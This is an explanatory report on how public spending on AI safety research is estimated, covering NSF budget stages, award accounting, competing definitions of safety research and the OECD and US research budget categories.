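# Classifying government grants and programs as AI safety research

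## What a figure for public AI safety spending contains

Governments pay for research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable and keeping them under human control, but they seldom publish the total they spend on it. That total has to be estimated from budgets and grant records, and the result depends a good deal on the method used.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the country's university research in computing. *Trust Issues*, a study of NSF awards from 2018 to 2022 by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, reports that NSF's dedicated programs for trustworthy AI came to around $20 million a year, about 2.5% of the nearly $800 million for AI research. Trustworthy AI here means AI that is robust, interpretable, fair and protective of privacy. The federation's analysts also read a random sample of award summaries and estimated that 10 to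 15% of the AI research money went mainly to trustworthy AI.

The 2.5% and 10 to 15% figures can both be right. The 2.5% covers only programs whose stated purpose is trustworthiness, while the 10 to 15% also includes awards from general computing programs, which may fund work such as making image-recognition software harder to fool. The denominators also differ, because the $800 million covers AI research across NSF and the sample came only from its computing directorate.

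### What the money pays for

AI safety research is, broadly, work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, without harmful side effects, once they are in real use. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University that tracks AI publications, based its definition on the problem that a system may do well in the laboratory but then meet different data or malicious inputs outside it. Research on that problem includes testing how a model copes with unfamiliar conditions, working out how it reaches its answers, and alignment, which means getting a system's behavior to match human values and intentions. A training method that only makes models more accurate would normally not count, even though accuracy somewhat affects reliability. ETO wrote its own definition because it found no authoritative one, and it asks readers to treat its counts as estimates.

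Much of the public money for AI safety work reaches researchers through awards. An award is a single grant, contract or cooperative agreement (a grant in which the agency takes a larger part in the work). It has an amount, dates and usually a public abstract. A program is a funding line or call under which an agency makes many awards. For example, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is a program, and each university team that won money under it holds an award.

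NSF's National AI Research Institutes are hubs that bring together universities, public agencies, companies and nonprofits, and one institute may combine research with teaching and outreach. NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and the office that coordinates them, or less than $20 million per institute. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) estimates that the average research grant in fiscal 2025 was about $192,000 a year for three years. Deciding whether one institute does safety research can therefore change a total as much as classifying thirty ordinary grants.

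An appropriation is the legal authority Congress gives an agency to commit money for a purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), Congress generally appropriates by account, and NSF has only six. Its main research account pays for biology, computing and Antarctic logistics, so an appropriation act will not usually show how much Congress gave to AI, let alone to AI safety.

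### Four amounts for one year

The US fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Money passes through four stages. The president requests an amount, Congress appropriates one, the agency commits money to awards, and the Treasury pays the bills as they come in. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calls a legally binding commitment an obligation and a payment an outlay.

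NSF's budget request gives the amounts requested and appropriated for the agency's main research account in fiscal 2025. The White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026), a chapter of the federal budget, gives the amounts committed and paid from that account that year.

| Stage | What it records | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The president's proposal to Congress | 8,045 |
| Appropriated | New authority to commit money | 7,177 |
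| Awarded (obligated) | Commitments NSF made during the year | 7,296 |
| Spent (outlays) | Payments during the year, net of receipts | 7,736 |

NSF committed more than Congress had newly appropriated because it could also draw on $142 million carried over from the previous year and $89 million recovered from older commitments. Describing the whole $7,296 million as "awarded" is slightly inaccurate, because grants and similar contributions made up $6,428 million of it. Most of the rest went on things like running facilities and buying services.

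The payments lag furthest behind. The U.S. Treasury's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances* sorts them by the year in which Congress provided the money. Only $779 million of the $7,736 million came from the two-year money provided for fiscal 2025, while $2,276 million came from the 2024 equivalent, $1,984 million from the 2023 equivalent, and smaller sums from as far back as 2019. A safety program that NSF launched in 2025 would therefore make up little of that year's payments, however large it was.

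The gaps also differ in direction. For fiscal 2026, the president requested $3.9 billion for the whole agency. A House committee proposed $7.0 billion and a Senate committee $9.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress settled on $8.75 billion, so a count based on the request would have missed more than half of the year's funding.

A tally of AI safety awards for 2026 could show a steep drop even though NSF's appropriation hardly changed. Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026) reported that NSF's 2026 budget fell by only 3%. In September, with less than a month left in the fiscal year, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the agency had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years. Both can be true because NSF has two years to commit its research money. In *Research and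 Related Activities*, a schedule from the White House budget office (OMB), officials expected $1.7 billion of the 2026 research money to remain uncommitted on October 1.

### How a multi-year award appears in the accounts

Most research awards last several years, and the accounts can assign the same award to different years. NSF's *Award & Continued Support* describes two types of grant. A standard grant provides a set level of support for a set period, with no stated intention of adding more. A continuing grant covers an initial period, usually a year, with a statement that NSF intends to pay for later periods if it has the funds and the results are good enough. Under NSF's *Chapter VI*, part of its guide to awards, the later installments also depend on an approved annual report. NSF can reduce them, though it rarely does.

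Suppose a team wins $1.2 million for four years, starting in 2025. NSF obligates the whole amount in 2025 if the award is a standard grant, or $300,000 in each of the four years if it is a continuing grant with equal installments. Payments follow the team's actual costs and may run into a fifth year, because the university can extend most grants once by up to twelve months at no extra cost. Dividing the total by the duration, as NSF does when it reports an "annualized award size", gives a steady $300,000 a year for either type of grant.

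Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026) instead counts a grant's full expected value on the date of the award. Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal research grants, does this mainly because daily data on obligations do not go back far enough for a long historical comparison, but it also argues that obligations have become misleading. When an agency pays the later installments of existing grants early, which budget officials call forward funding, its obligations stay high even as it makes fewer new awards. Counting by award date avoids that distortion, but it produces sudden jumps in years with a few large awards and includes money that a continuing grant may never receive.

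### The sum behind every total

Whatever the source of the data, a total built from awards has the same form:

*T* = Σ (*A* × *c* × *s*)

For each award, *A* is the amount, and *c* is 1 if the award counts as safety research and 0 if it does not. The share of the award's money that goes to safety is *s*, a number between 0 and 1. The total *T* is the sum of *A* × *c* × *s* over all awards in the pool, so it also depends on which agencies and years the analyst chose to include.

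The value of *A* depends on the choice of stage and booking method, and on whether the analyst assigns a monetary value to support given as computing time or data instead of cash. The value of *c* depends on how safety research is defined and how the awards that meet the definition are found. The value of *s* depends on the rule for mixed-purpose awards, which pursue safety along with other aims. An analyst can apportion the money, assigning only part of it to safety, or follow a primary-purpose rule and count each award in full under its main aim.

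An example pool of three awards shows how the counting rule changes the safety total. The first award, worth $600,000, deals entirely with robustness. The second, worth $1 million, aims at a more accurate model for reading medical scans, with about a quarter of the effort going into making its answers interpretable. The third, worth $400,000, applies existing software to crop forecasts. Apportioning each award by its share of safety work gives a total of $850,000. The primary-purpose rule gives $600,000, because the scan project's main aim is accuracy. Counting in full every award with any safety content gives $1.6 million. The choice had a smaller effect in the Federation of American Scientists' sample, where including awards with a partial focus on trustworthy AI raised the share to roughly 18%.

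### Errors in finding the awards

NSF funded 8,377 competitive awards in fiscal 2025. Few people who want a total for AI safety will read that many abstracts, so most search by keyword or train software to sort them, and both methods misclassify some awards.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 awards, 50 are safety research by the chosen definition. The base rate, which is the share of the pool that is safety research, is 5%. A keyword search tags 80 awards as safety research, and 40 of the tags are correct. Precision is the share of tagged awards that are correctly tagged, which is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of safety awards that the search found, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

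A small error rate lowers precision more when the base rate is low. The imagined search wrongly tagged only about 4% of the other awards (40 of 950), yet half of its list is wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 awards had been safety research, the same error rates would have produced about 400 correct tags and 21 wrong ones, for a precision of 95%. Safety research is a small part of most research budgets, so a method that looks accurate in a balanced test can do badly on a real grant database.

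Precision and recall are usually calculated from the number of awards, so they can misrepresent how much of the spending a search has found. If one of the ten awards the search missed is a $17 million award for an institute and every other award is an average NSF grant, the search has found 80% of the awards but only about half of the money.

A total can also count the same money twice. In its 2027 request, NSF lists $655 million for AI and $231 million for quantum information science, and notes in a footnote that the AI figure may overlap with other topics. NSF also plans new investments where AI and quantum research meet. An award for that work could be included in both figures, so adding them would count it twice. The same can happen between agencies. NSF received and committed $39 million from the Defense Department in fiscal 2025, so adding the Defense Department's research spending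 to NSF's awards could count that money twice.

### Who makes the tallies

Agencies count spending to explain their budgets. NSF reports its AI funding to Congress as evidence that it is following national priorities, and the figure covers education and computing infrastructure as well as research. The figure also changes a good deal from year to year. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists $636 million in the plan for fiscal 2024, and the 2027 request lists $965 million in the plan for 2025. The Congressional Research Service gives legislators the request alongside the committees' proposals and earlier appropriations.

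Advocates use tallies to make a case for funding. *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), from the Association of American Universities, cites $700 million a year for AI researchers and infrastructure in a passage on competition with China. The Federation of American Scientists estimated a share of AI funding, which it thought would be more useful to a funder comparing lines of research, and then recommended that NSF spend more on trustworthy AI. Researchers who study science itself want to follow a field over time. ETO does this with published papers, which don't list dollar amounts, so its counts can show who is active in AI safety but not what anyone paid.

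Any figure for public AI safety spending depends on how broadly safety research is defined. A narrow definition counts only research aimed at severe risks from advanced AI, such as work on misaligned systems or systems that escape human control. A middle definition adds technical work on reliability, which covers robustness, interpretability, monitoring, and verification (checking that a system meets its specification). A broad definition adds fairness, privacy, accountability, and other work labeled trustworthy or responsible AI. The federation's figure of 10 to 15% is based on a broad definition. ETO's definition falls between the middle and broad ones, because it includes research on bias but excludes most research on privacy.

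## Does trustworthy, responsible or robust AI research count as safety research?

Most awards for trustworthy or responsible AI count as safety research under a broad definition but not a narrow one. Awards for robustness also count under a middle definition. Researchers who sorted thousands of papers have written versions of these definitions, and the exact wording resolves many cases that a one-line summary leaves open.

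### The definitions in writing

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorts papers from ten AI conferences using a narrow definition of safety research. The definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, including AI help with making biological or nuclear weapons. Silva and Oduro chose it because leading AI developers use it in the policies that commit them to act on certain risks. They put work on making an ordinary image classifier more robust in a separate class, reliability.

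*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) defines AI safety as the technical problem of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and true to their intended behavior. This definition is close to the middle one and covers alignment, robustness and interpretability as well as catastrophic risk. The paper places bias, privacy and accountability in a second field, AI ethics.

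*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) limits safety to non-adversarial settings, where nobody is trying to make the system fail. Under that definition, an award for protecting a model from manipulated inputs is security research, and a middle total would exclude it.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue on philosophical grounds that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad definition includes research on biased hiring software as well as research on AI-assisted terrorism. It excludes some work on responsible AI, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI or on justice after an AI system has hurt someone, because that work is not mainly about preventing harm. An analyst who counts every award labeled "responsible AI" is therefore using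 a wider definition than theirs.

### ETO's definition, clause by clause

ETO defines AI safety research as research focused on getting AI systems to perform their intended functions in real-world conditions, with minimal adverse side effects. It then explains nearly every phrase in this definition.

"Research" includes reviews and analytic commentary but usually excludes research agendas and studies of the field itself, such as polls of researchers. An award to count safety papers would therefore not be classified as safety research.

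ETO's definition uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's meaning of "AI systems", which is roughly any machine-based system that turns data into predictions, recommendations or decisions for some objective. There is no minimum level of capability, so a credit-scoring model qualifies, as does the most advanced chatbot. This is the biggest difference between ETO's definition and the narrow one.

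"Focused on" sets two conditions. Safety must be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article is not enough. The link to safe deployment must also be direct. In ETO's example, an article arguing that developers should prefer utilitarian ethics to duty-based ethics would probably not count, but an article on a method for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably would.

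Research on bias counts as safety research because of the phrase "intended function." Developers seldom spell out everything they intend, so ETO assumes that they don't want their systems to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. Under this assumption, a credit-scoring model that illegally discriminates by race is malfunctioning, even if it predicts defaults well.

"Side effects" must follow directly from what a deployed system does, so research on how widespread AI use might eventually destabilize some kinds of government does not count. This could exclude work that people worried about severe risks would want to keep.

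ETO also lists topics. Those it ordinarily includes are:

- robustness, including malicious inputs and unfamiliar data
- explainability
- alignment, and ways of specifying a system's goals correctly
- bias in AI systems or their training data
- monitoring, control, and testing in deployment environments
- putting a specific conception of fairness into practice
- systems that work well with people

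ETO excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning, general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, and arguments about what fairness means. It also excludes the use of AI to address safety problems that exist independently of AI, such as crime or computer intrusions. This rule is particularly useful for grants, because an abstract can contain both "AI" and "safety" when, for example, the project uses AI to inspect bridges.

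ETO includes governance measures that affect how systems perform, but it considers public policy research less likely to qualify because it usually aims to change other people's incentives. An award to test an audit procedure might qualify where an award to compare liability laws would not. ETO leaves out articles whose subject is unclear.

Switching from a narrow definition to ETO's, which ETO calls "broad by design", can remove awards as well as add them. Silva and Oduro's narrow class can include policy and strategy research on advanced AI, much of which ETO would exclude.

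### NIST's list of trustworthy characteristics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
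- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST lists "safe" as only one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and defines it narrowly. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Under NIST's definitions, an award for fair lending software funds trustworthy AI research but not safety research.

NIST's list and ETO's definition agree on robustness, explainability and bias. They differ most visibly on privacy, and also on accuracy, which NIST treats as part of being valid and reliable. NIST wrote its list to describe systems, so it has no equivalent of the "focused on" test. An analyst who used the list alone to filter grants would count much capability research (research meant to make AI systems better at tasks) as safety research, because most machine-learning projects aim to improve accuracy.

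The list may also change. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a revision is in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Anyone who ties a definition of safety research to the framework should record which version they used, because a revised list could change the totals for past years even if the awards stayed the same.

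### The case for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people study AI safety to reduce harm, and that a definition limited to catastrophes leaves out harms AI systems already cause. The definition also influences which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge each project by how much harm of any kind it can prevent.

Roytburg and Miller describe a sharper version, the "distraction argument". Its proponents say that concern about unlikely future catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from people AI systems are hurting now. If they are right, a total based on a narrow definition of safety research gives official standing to bad priorities.

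There is also a technical argument for counting this work as safety research. Safety researchers develop interpretability methods to understand how a model reaches its answers, and Roytburg and Miller point out that auditors could use the same methods to look for discrimination. Near and distant risks are also hard to separate. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that some problems arise on both timescales, including adversarial robustness and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down).

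That review is weaker evidence that safety research is broad than its size suggests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find a lot of robustness research. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, such as systems tampering with their own reward signal. The search ended in November 2023 and relied mainly on peer-reviewed work, although many safety researchers publish first in preprints and online forums.

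Someone who favors a narrow count can accept most of the case for breadth. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue about what the field ought to include, whereas a spending total is a measurement. Someone may agree that research on bias prevents real harm and still need to know how much public money goes toward keeping advanced systems under human control. Knowing that the two kinds of research share methods is not enough to determine that amount, because an award for interpretability could lead to a test for deception, a test for discrimination, or neither.

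### How much safety and ethics research overlap

The choice between definitions would matter less if most projects dealt with both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller looked for this overlap in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, leaving 6,442.

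Each remaining paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and is mixed. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were purely safety, 45.9% were purely ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

The pure and mixed labels depend on which keywords a paper uses, so they can mislead. For example, "explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants would be labeled pure safety if it used no ethics keyword. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labeled by hand, the safety list had a false-positive rate of 41% and the ethics list 56%. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but it did not set the pure and mixed labels.

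The same study found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers in the same category. But 51% of researchers with at least two papers had a mixed record, meaning they had used both vocabularies at some point, though rarely in the same paper.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured the gap differently, using a language model to score how far each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field. About half the papers came from two AI ethics conferences and half from safety research. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. This suggests that few projects will fall under both headings, but it is poor evidence that researchers deliberately avoid each other, because a paper on drone control that never mentions discrimination would get the lowest score. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found concerns that the fields share, including transparency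 and weak governance.

Because so few papers mix safety and ethics, moving from a middle to a broad definition greatly increases the total. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 3,483 papers were either pure safety or mixed, and adding the pure ethics papers raises the count by 85%. Grants may divide differently, since two of the 12 conferences in the collection specialize in ethics.

Moving from the middle definition to the narrow one makes an even larger difference. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 papers in the new study that Roytburg and Miller had already labeled as safety research, and applied the narrow rule to them.

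| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers |
|---|---|
| Safety (narrow) | 27.3% |
| Reliability | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

By contrast, 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as ethics kept that label. The two studies largely agree about what ethics research is, but they disagree about how much ordinary technical work counts as safety research. Two people reading computer science grants are most likely to disagree about that question too.

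### The case for a narrow definition

A broad total can be large even when very few people work on the most severe risks. Of the 69,290 papers in Silva and Oduro's study, 2,182 were safety papers under the narrow definition and 4,226 were ethics papers. Only 28 dealt mainly with any of four topics: controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, detecting scheming and deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Those 28 make up 1.3% of the narrow count and 0.4% of the safety and ethics papers combined. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and industry reports, so these topics are probably less neglected than those percentages suggest.

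Broad totals can also hide how quickly narrow safety research is growing. Its share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, about a thirteenfold increase. Over the same period, the combined share of safety and ethics papers rose from 5.1% to 12.4%, about a 2.4-fold increase.

Labels also attract money. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a 2023 list of alignment research, Gavin complained that the field had half-abandoned the term "AI safety" because of "motivated semantic creep", and expected "alignment" to attract people who would misuse the word for funding and goodwill. A narrow definition makes it harder for a project to qualify as safety research by changing its title.

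However, a narrow total can also hide neglected topics. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) account for 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. A government could fund those three generously and spend nothing on detecting scheming, and the narrow total would still be high. Only a breakdown by topic would show the gap, whether the count is narrow or broad.

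A narrow definition also requires someone to decide which harms are severe. Silva and Oduro adopted one partly to criticize that decision. They argue that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how serious the harm is. Severity is hard to judge from an abstract in any case, since 37% of the narrow safety papers did not describe any harm.

A narrow focus doesn't keep out ordinary product development either. Gavin's list includes tuning models on human preferences, which commercial developers do routinely. The entry gives estimates of about 1,000 full-time workers and resources equal to "some large fraction of the AI industry". Gavin describes this work as part of several research agendas rather than a separate one, but anyone tallying safety research still needs a rule for whether to count it.

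People who count this work as safety research and people who don't both have a fair complaint about single totals. An analyst who tags awards by topic can publish narrow, middle and broad subtotals from the same data, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

### A dispute over NSF's safety awards

The comments under Gavin's list show how widely two informed people can differ over the same awards. They discussed researchers funded by NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, whose name identifies safety as its purpose. The list's compiler thought only one of these researchers was doing work relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of task.

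A reader who looked through the abstracts disagreed and thought most of the projects were potentially relevant to AGI safety. The reader also questioned whether AGI safety and near-term safety are sharply divided. As further evidence, the reader noted that Open Philanthropy, a funder with a long interest in severe AI risks, was a partner in the program and that its staff helped evaluate the projects.

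The partnership is some evidence of what the funders hoped for, but it doesn't establish what each project does. Much of the disagreement may come from the compiler and the reader answering different questions. The compiler judged researchers by whether their work was relevant, while the reader judged abstracts by whether the work might be. A tally would include almost none of the program under the compiler's test and most of it under the reader's.

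### Five sample abstracts

The table applies the three definitions and ETO's to five invented abstracts. The narrow column follows the strict wording, which counts research only if it aims at severe risks from advanced AI.

| Sample abstract | Narrow | Middle | ETO | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial robustness.** We train an image classifier to stay accurate when an attacker alters a few pixels. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
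| **Fair lending.** We test whether a credit model rejects equally qualified applicants of different races at different rates, and correct the gap. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Federated learning.** We train one diagnostic model across several hospitals, so that patient records never leave the hospital and stay private. | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Interpretability of language models.** We trace which internal components a large language model uses to recall facts. | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
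| **Safe reinforcement learning for drones.** We train a drone controller by trial and error while keeping its collision rate below a fixed limit. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If each award were worth $500,000, the middle total would be $1.5 million, ETO's $2 million and the broad total $2.5 million. The narrow total would be $0 or $500,000, depending on the interpretability award. Its abstract mentions no severe risk, so a strict reader would not count it as safety research. Silva and Oduro would, because their rules include general insight into how models represent information, whatever the stated motive.

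Small changes to the other abstracts would change the answers. If the adversarial robustness project protected a language model instead of an image classifier, Silva and Oduro would count it as safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff would exclude it either way, because it involves an attacker. If the hospitals chose federated learning only because their files were too large to move, the project would have no privacy aim and would no longer count toward the broad total either.

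Readers could disagree about whether the drone project counts as safety research, even though "safe" is in its title. Safe reinforcement learning is one of the main clusters in *AI Safety for Everyone*, but Silva and Oduro reclassified some papers on conservative reinforcement learning as general machine learning because they judged that the papers use safety vocabulary in another sense.

### What makes a definition usable

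A usable definition needs written exclusions, because two people can agree that safety research makes AI reliable and still disagree about whether a faster training method or an AI system for spotting burglars counts. ETO's definition excludes both. ETO developed its exclusions by having staff label articles using drafts of the definition and revising it several times. It then trained a classifier on the staff's labels.

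A definition also needs worked borderline cases. Silva and Oduro's rules put privacy-preserving learning under ethics but attacks that extract private data from a language model under safety, which few readers would guess from the definition alone. The full instructions for the detailed coding ran to about 4,100 words and included a definition of every subtopic and worked cases on topics such as fairness algorithms and attacks on language models.

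Finally, different readers should reach the same answers. The simplest measure is the share of awards on which two readers agree, but this flatters everyone when safety awards are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two readers each tag 5% of awards as safety. If they tagged at random, they would agree on 90.5% of awards, nearly always because neither reader tagged the award. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

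Published agreement scores need checking. For example, Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two people who checked 120 of the language model's decisions. The two agreed on 111 of the 120, which is exactly 92.5%, so the figure appears to be raw agreement with no correction for chance.

Silva and Oduro compared two language models given the same written instructions. The models agreed on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics for 98% of papers, with a kappa of 0.89. Agreement fell to 85% and kappa to 0.46 on whether that concern was a main goal of the paper or a side note. Kappa fell partly because most papers passed this second test, and a statistic less sensitive to such imbalance gave 0.79. Still, this was the least reliable label in the study, and it closely resembles ETO's "focused on" test. Readers applying a definition to grants are likely to disagree more about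 whether safety is an award's main purpose than about its topic, so most of the definition's worked examples should address purpose.

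## What official research budgets record, and the missing safety category

The standard international system for classifying research budgets has no heading for AI safety, and neither does the US system for computing research. Both sets of figures include money for safety work, but it is mixed with money for other things, so they don't show how much a government spends on AI safety research.

### The international headings

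The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) writes the rules that many governments follow when they report research spending. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines research and development (R&D) as creative, systematic work to add to the stock of knowledge and devise new uses for it. An activity must meet five criteria:

- It aims at new findings.
- It rests on original ideas.
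- Its outcome, cost or duration is uncertain at the start.
- It follows a plan and a budget, and the team keeps records.
- Other people could use or reproduce the results.

A project to invent a test for deception in language models would normally qualify as research. Paying a hospital to install existing monitoring software would not, because it adds nothing to what experts already know. Routine testing doesn't qualify either. The definition distinguishes research from other activities without identifying which research is about safety.

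The OECD also has rules for sorting a government's research budget by purpose. Statisticians identify the budget items that may fund research and estimate how much of each goes to research. They then assign that money to 14 socio-economic objectives, such as health, energy, defense and the general advancement of knowledge. The OECD suggests using the amounts the legislature appropriates. This makes the statistics available early, but they won't match a tally of awards.

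Each budget item goes under its primary objective. In the OECD's example, a defense ministry's funding for fuel cells to power remote military sites counts as defense, even though the research concerns energy. By the same rule, a health ministry's award for making a diagnostic model more robust would count as health. A science agency's award for interpretability would probably count as general advancement of knowledge. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the two parts of that category made up 53.7% of government research budgets in the EU in 2021.

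A separate OECD classification sorts research by field. Its more detailed second level includes computer and information sciences but not AI, so a grant for interpreting language models is counted in the same category as a grant for making databases faster.

Countries may record secondary objectives in their own statistics, so a government could mark safety awards that way. Adding safety to the shared list would probably take years. The European list behind the 14 objectives dates from 1969. The version used for the 2021 figures dates from 2007, and Eurostat had started work on it in 2003 or 2004.

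### The twelve US categories

The US government classifies its computing research in more detail. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) coordinates this research across federal agencies, which report their budgets under twelve Program Component Areas. One covers AI and another covers cyber security and privacy. The other ten cover robotics, networked physical systems, software quality, data management, communication networks, electronics, human interaction with computers, education, and two kinds of work on high-capability computing.

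None of the twelve categories is for safety. NITRD's definitions for fiscal 2026 list "ensuring safety and security" as one part of the AI category, which also includes fundamental methods, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal questions, datasets, and evaluation.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the program's annual report to Congress, divides the AI category into six focus areas. Security and resilience, the area closest to safety, covers making AI systems easier to interpret and control, but also countering cyberattacks that use AI. The report gives no dollar amount for any focus area.

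It does give amounts for the whole AI category, and for AI research that agencies report under the other eleven.

| $ million | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI category | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI research in other categories | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

The drop in 2026 is only proposed. Congress gave NSF more than twice what the president had requested for the agency that year, so actual spending on AI research may be much higher than the table shows. The figures also include military research, which made up about 30% of the AI category in 2024.

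### How agencies estimate the AI share of other research

Agencies report each activity in full under one category. A second table shows how much of the money in the other eleven categories supports AI. This apportioning appears fairly rough.

In 2024, NSF attributed $26.3 million of its $52.6 million for robotics to AI, exactly half. The AI share was 40% for human interaction, 30% for data management, 20% for networked physical systems and 10% for software. These round numbers suggest that NSF officials estimated a percentage for each category instead of adding up individual awards.

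A change in the percentage of a budget attributed to AI can look like a change in AI spending. For 2025, the share of NSF's software research attributed to AI doubled to 20%. That raised the amount attributed to AI from $7.0 million to $13.2 million, although NSF's software budget fell.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) contributed $979.8 million of the $1,674.3 million in the 2024 table, more than half of it from data management. Its AI share of data management was 40.3% in all three years, which again looks like a fixed percentage. The OECD recommends publishing such percentages so that users can check them, but the US report gives only the resulting dollar amounts.

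Suppose NSF awards $900,000 for research on keeping warehouse robots from injuring workers. The whole amount would go under robotics, and at NSF's 2024 rate, half of it would also appear in the AI table. Neither table would show that the award was for safety.

### Where safety research ends up

NITRD tells agencies to report an activity under the category most specific to it. General methods for machine vision belong under AI, but research on robots belongs under robotics even if the robots use machine vision. Research on attacks that exploit flaws in an AI system's goals belongs under AI, while using AI to improve cybersecurity belongs under cyber security and privacy.

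The next table applies the OECD and US rules to the five sample abstracts from the previous section. The funders are assumed, and officials could reasonably classify some of the awards differently.

| Sample award | Funder | OECD objective | OECD field | US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | NSF | General knowledge | Computer science | AI |
| Fair lending | NSF | General knowledge | Computer science | AI |
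| Federated learning | NIH | Health | Computer science or health sciences | AI, data management, or cyber security and privacy |
| Interpretability | NSF | General knowledge | Computer science | AI |
| Safe drone control | Defense Department | Defense | Information engineering | Robotics |

Someone who looked only in the AI category would miss the drone award and perhaps the federated learning award. The awards they did find would be mixed with capability research, because the category also covers basic work on perception, learning, planning and reasoning.

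Going by the category descriptions, safety work can fall under several categories. Robotics includes safe interaction between robots and people. Networked physical systems includes "assured autonomy", or showing that a self-directing system will behave as intended. Software quality includes testing and assurance, and cyber security and privacy includes making AI systems secure. In 2024, agencies attributed $319.1 million of the money in these four categories to AI. Some of that was probably safety research, but the tables don't show how much.

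An earlier report, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), explains large changes in each agency's budget. A few of the explanations mention safety work:

- The Department of Homeland Security requested $16 million more for a group of projects that included AI security and assurance. It put the money under cyber security and privacy.
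- The National Nuclear Security Administration requested $30 million more for computing equipment to red-team advanced AI systems, including for risks to critical infrastructure. It put the money under AI.
- The Department of Energy requested $28.8 million more under AI for trustworthy AI, privacy technology, AI for science and graduate fellowships combined.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was ending several programs, including one called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. This lowered its budget for both AI and data management.

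The DARPA entry also suggests that even the broadest official AI figure left out some money for making AI harder to fool. The robustness program was partly responsible for a $21.0 million fall in DARPA's data management budget, but the table of AI research in other categories included none of that budget.

These explanations can help someone find safety programs, but they can't be added up to get a total. They cover only large budget changes, so a safety program with a steady budget would never appear. The 2026 report replaces them with a general paragraph about the whole budget.

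### Two official totals for 2024

An older NITRD web page lists federal AI research in 2024 at $2,977.5 million, about $934 million less than the 2026 report does. The page describes its figures as "nondefense", but its totals match a table in the 2024 report that includes the Defense Department and DARPA, so military research doesn't explain the gap.

Neither report announces a change in scope, and both use the same twelve categories. The older figures are the amounts agencies expected to spend under the appropriations Congress had passed, while the newer ones are final budget amounts. The table shows the effect on the AI category only.

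| 2024 AI category, $ million | 2024 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | 400.1 | 550.0 |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear security agency | 157.7 | 291.6 |
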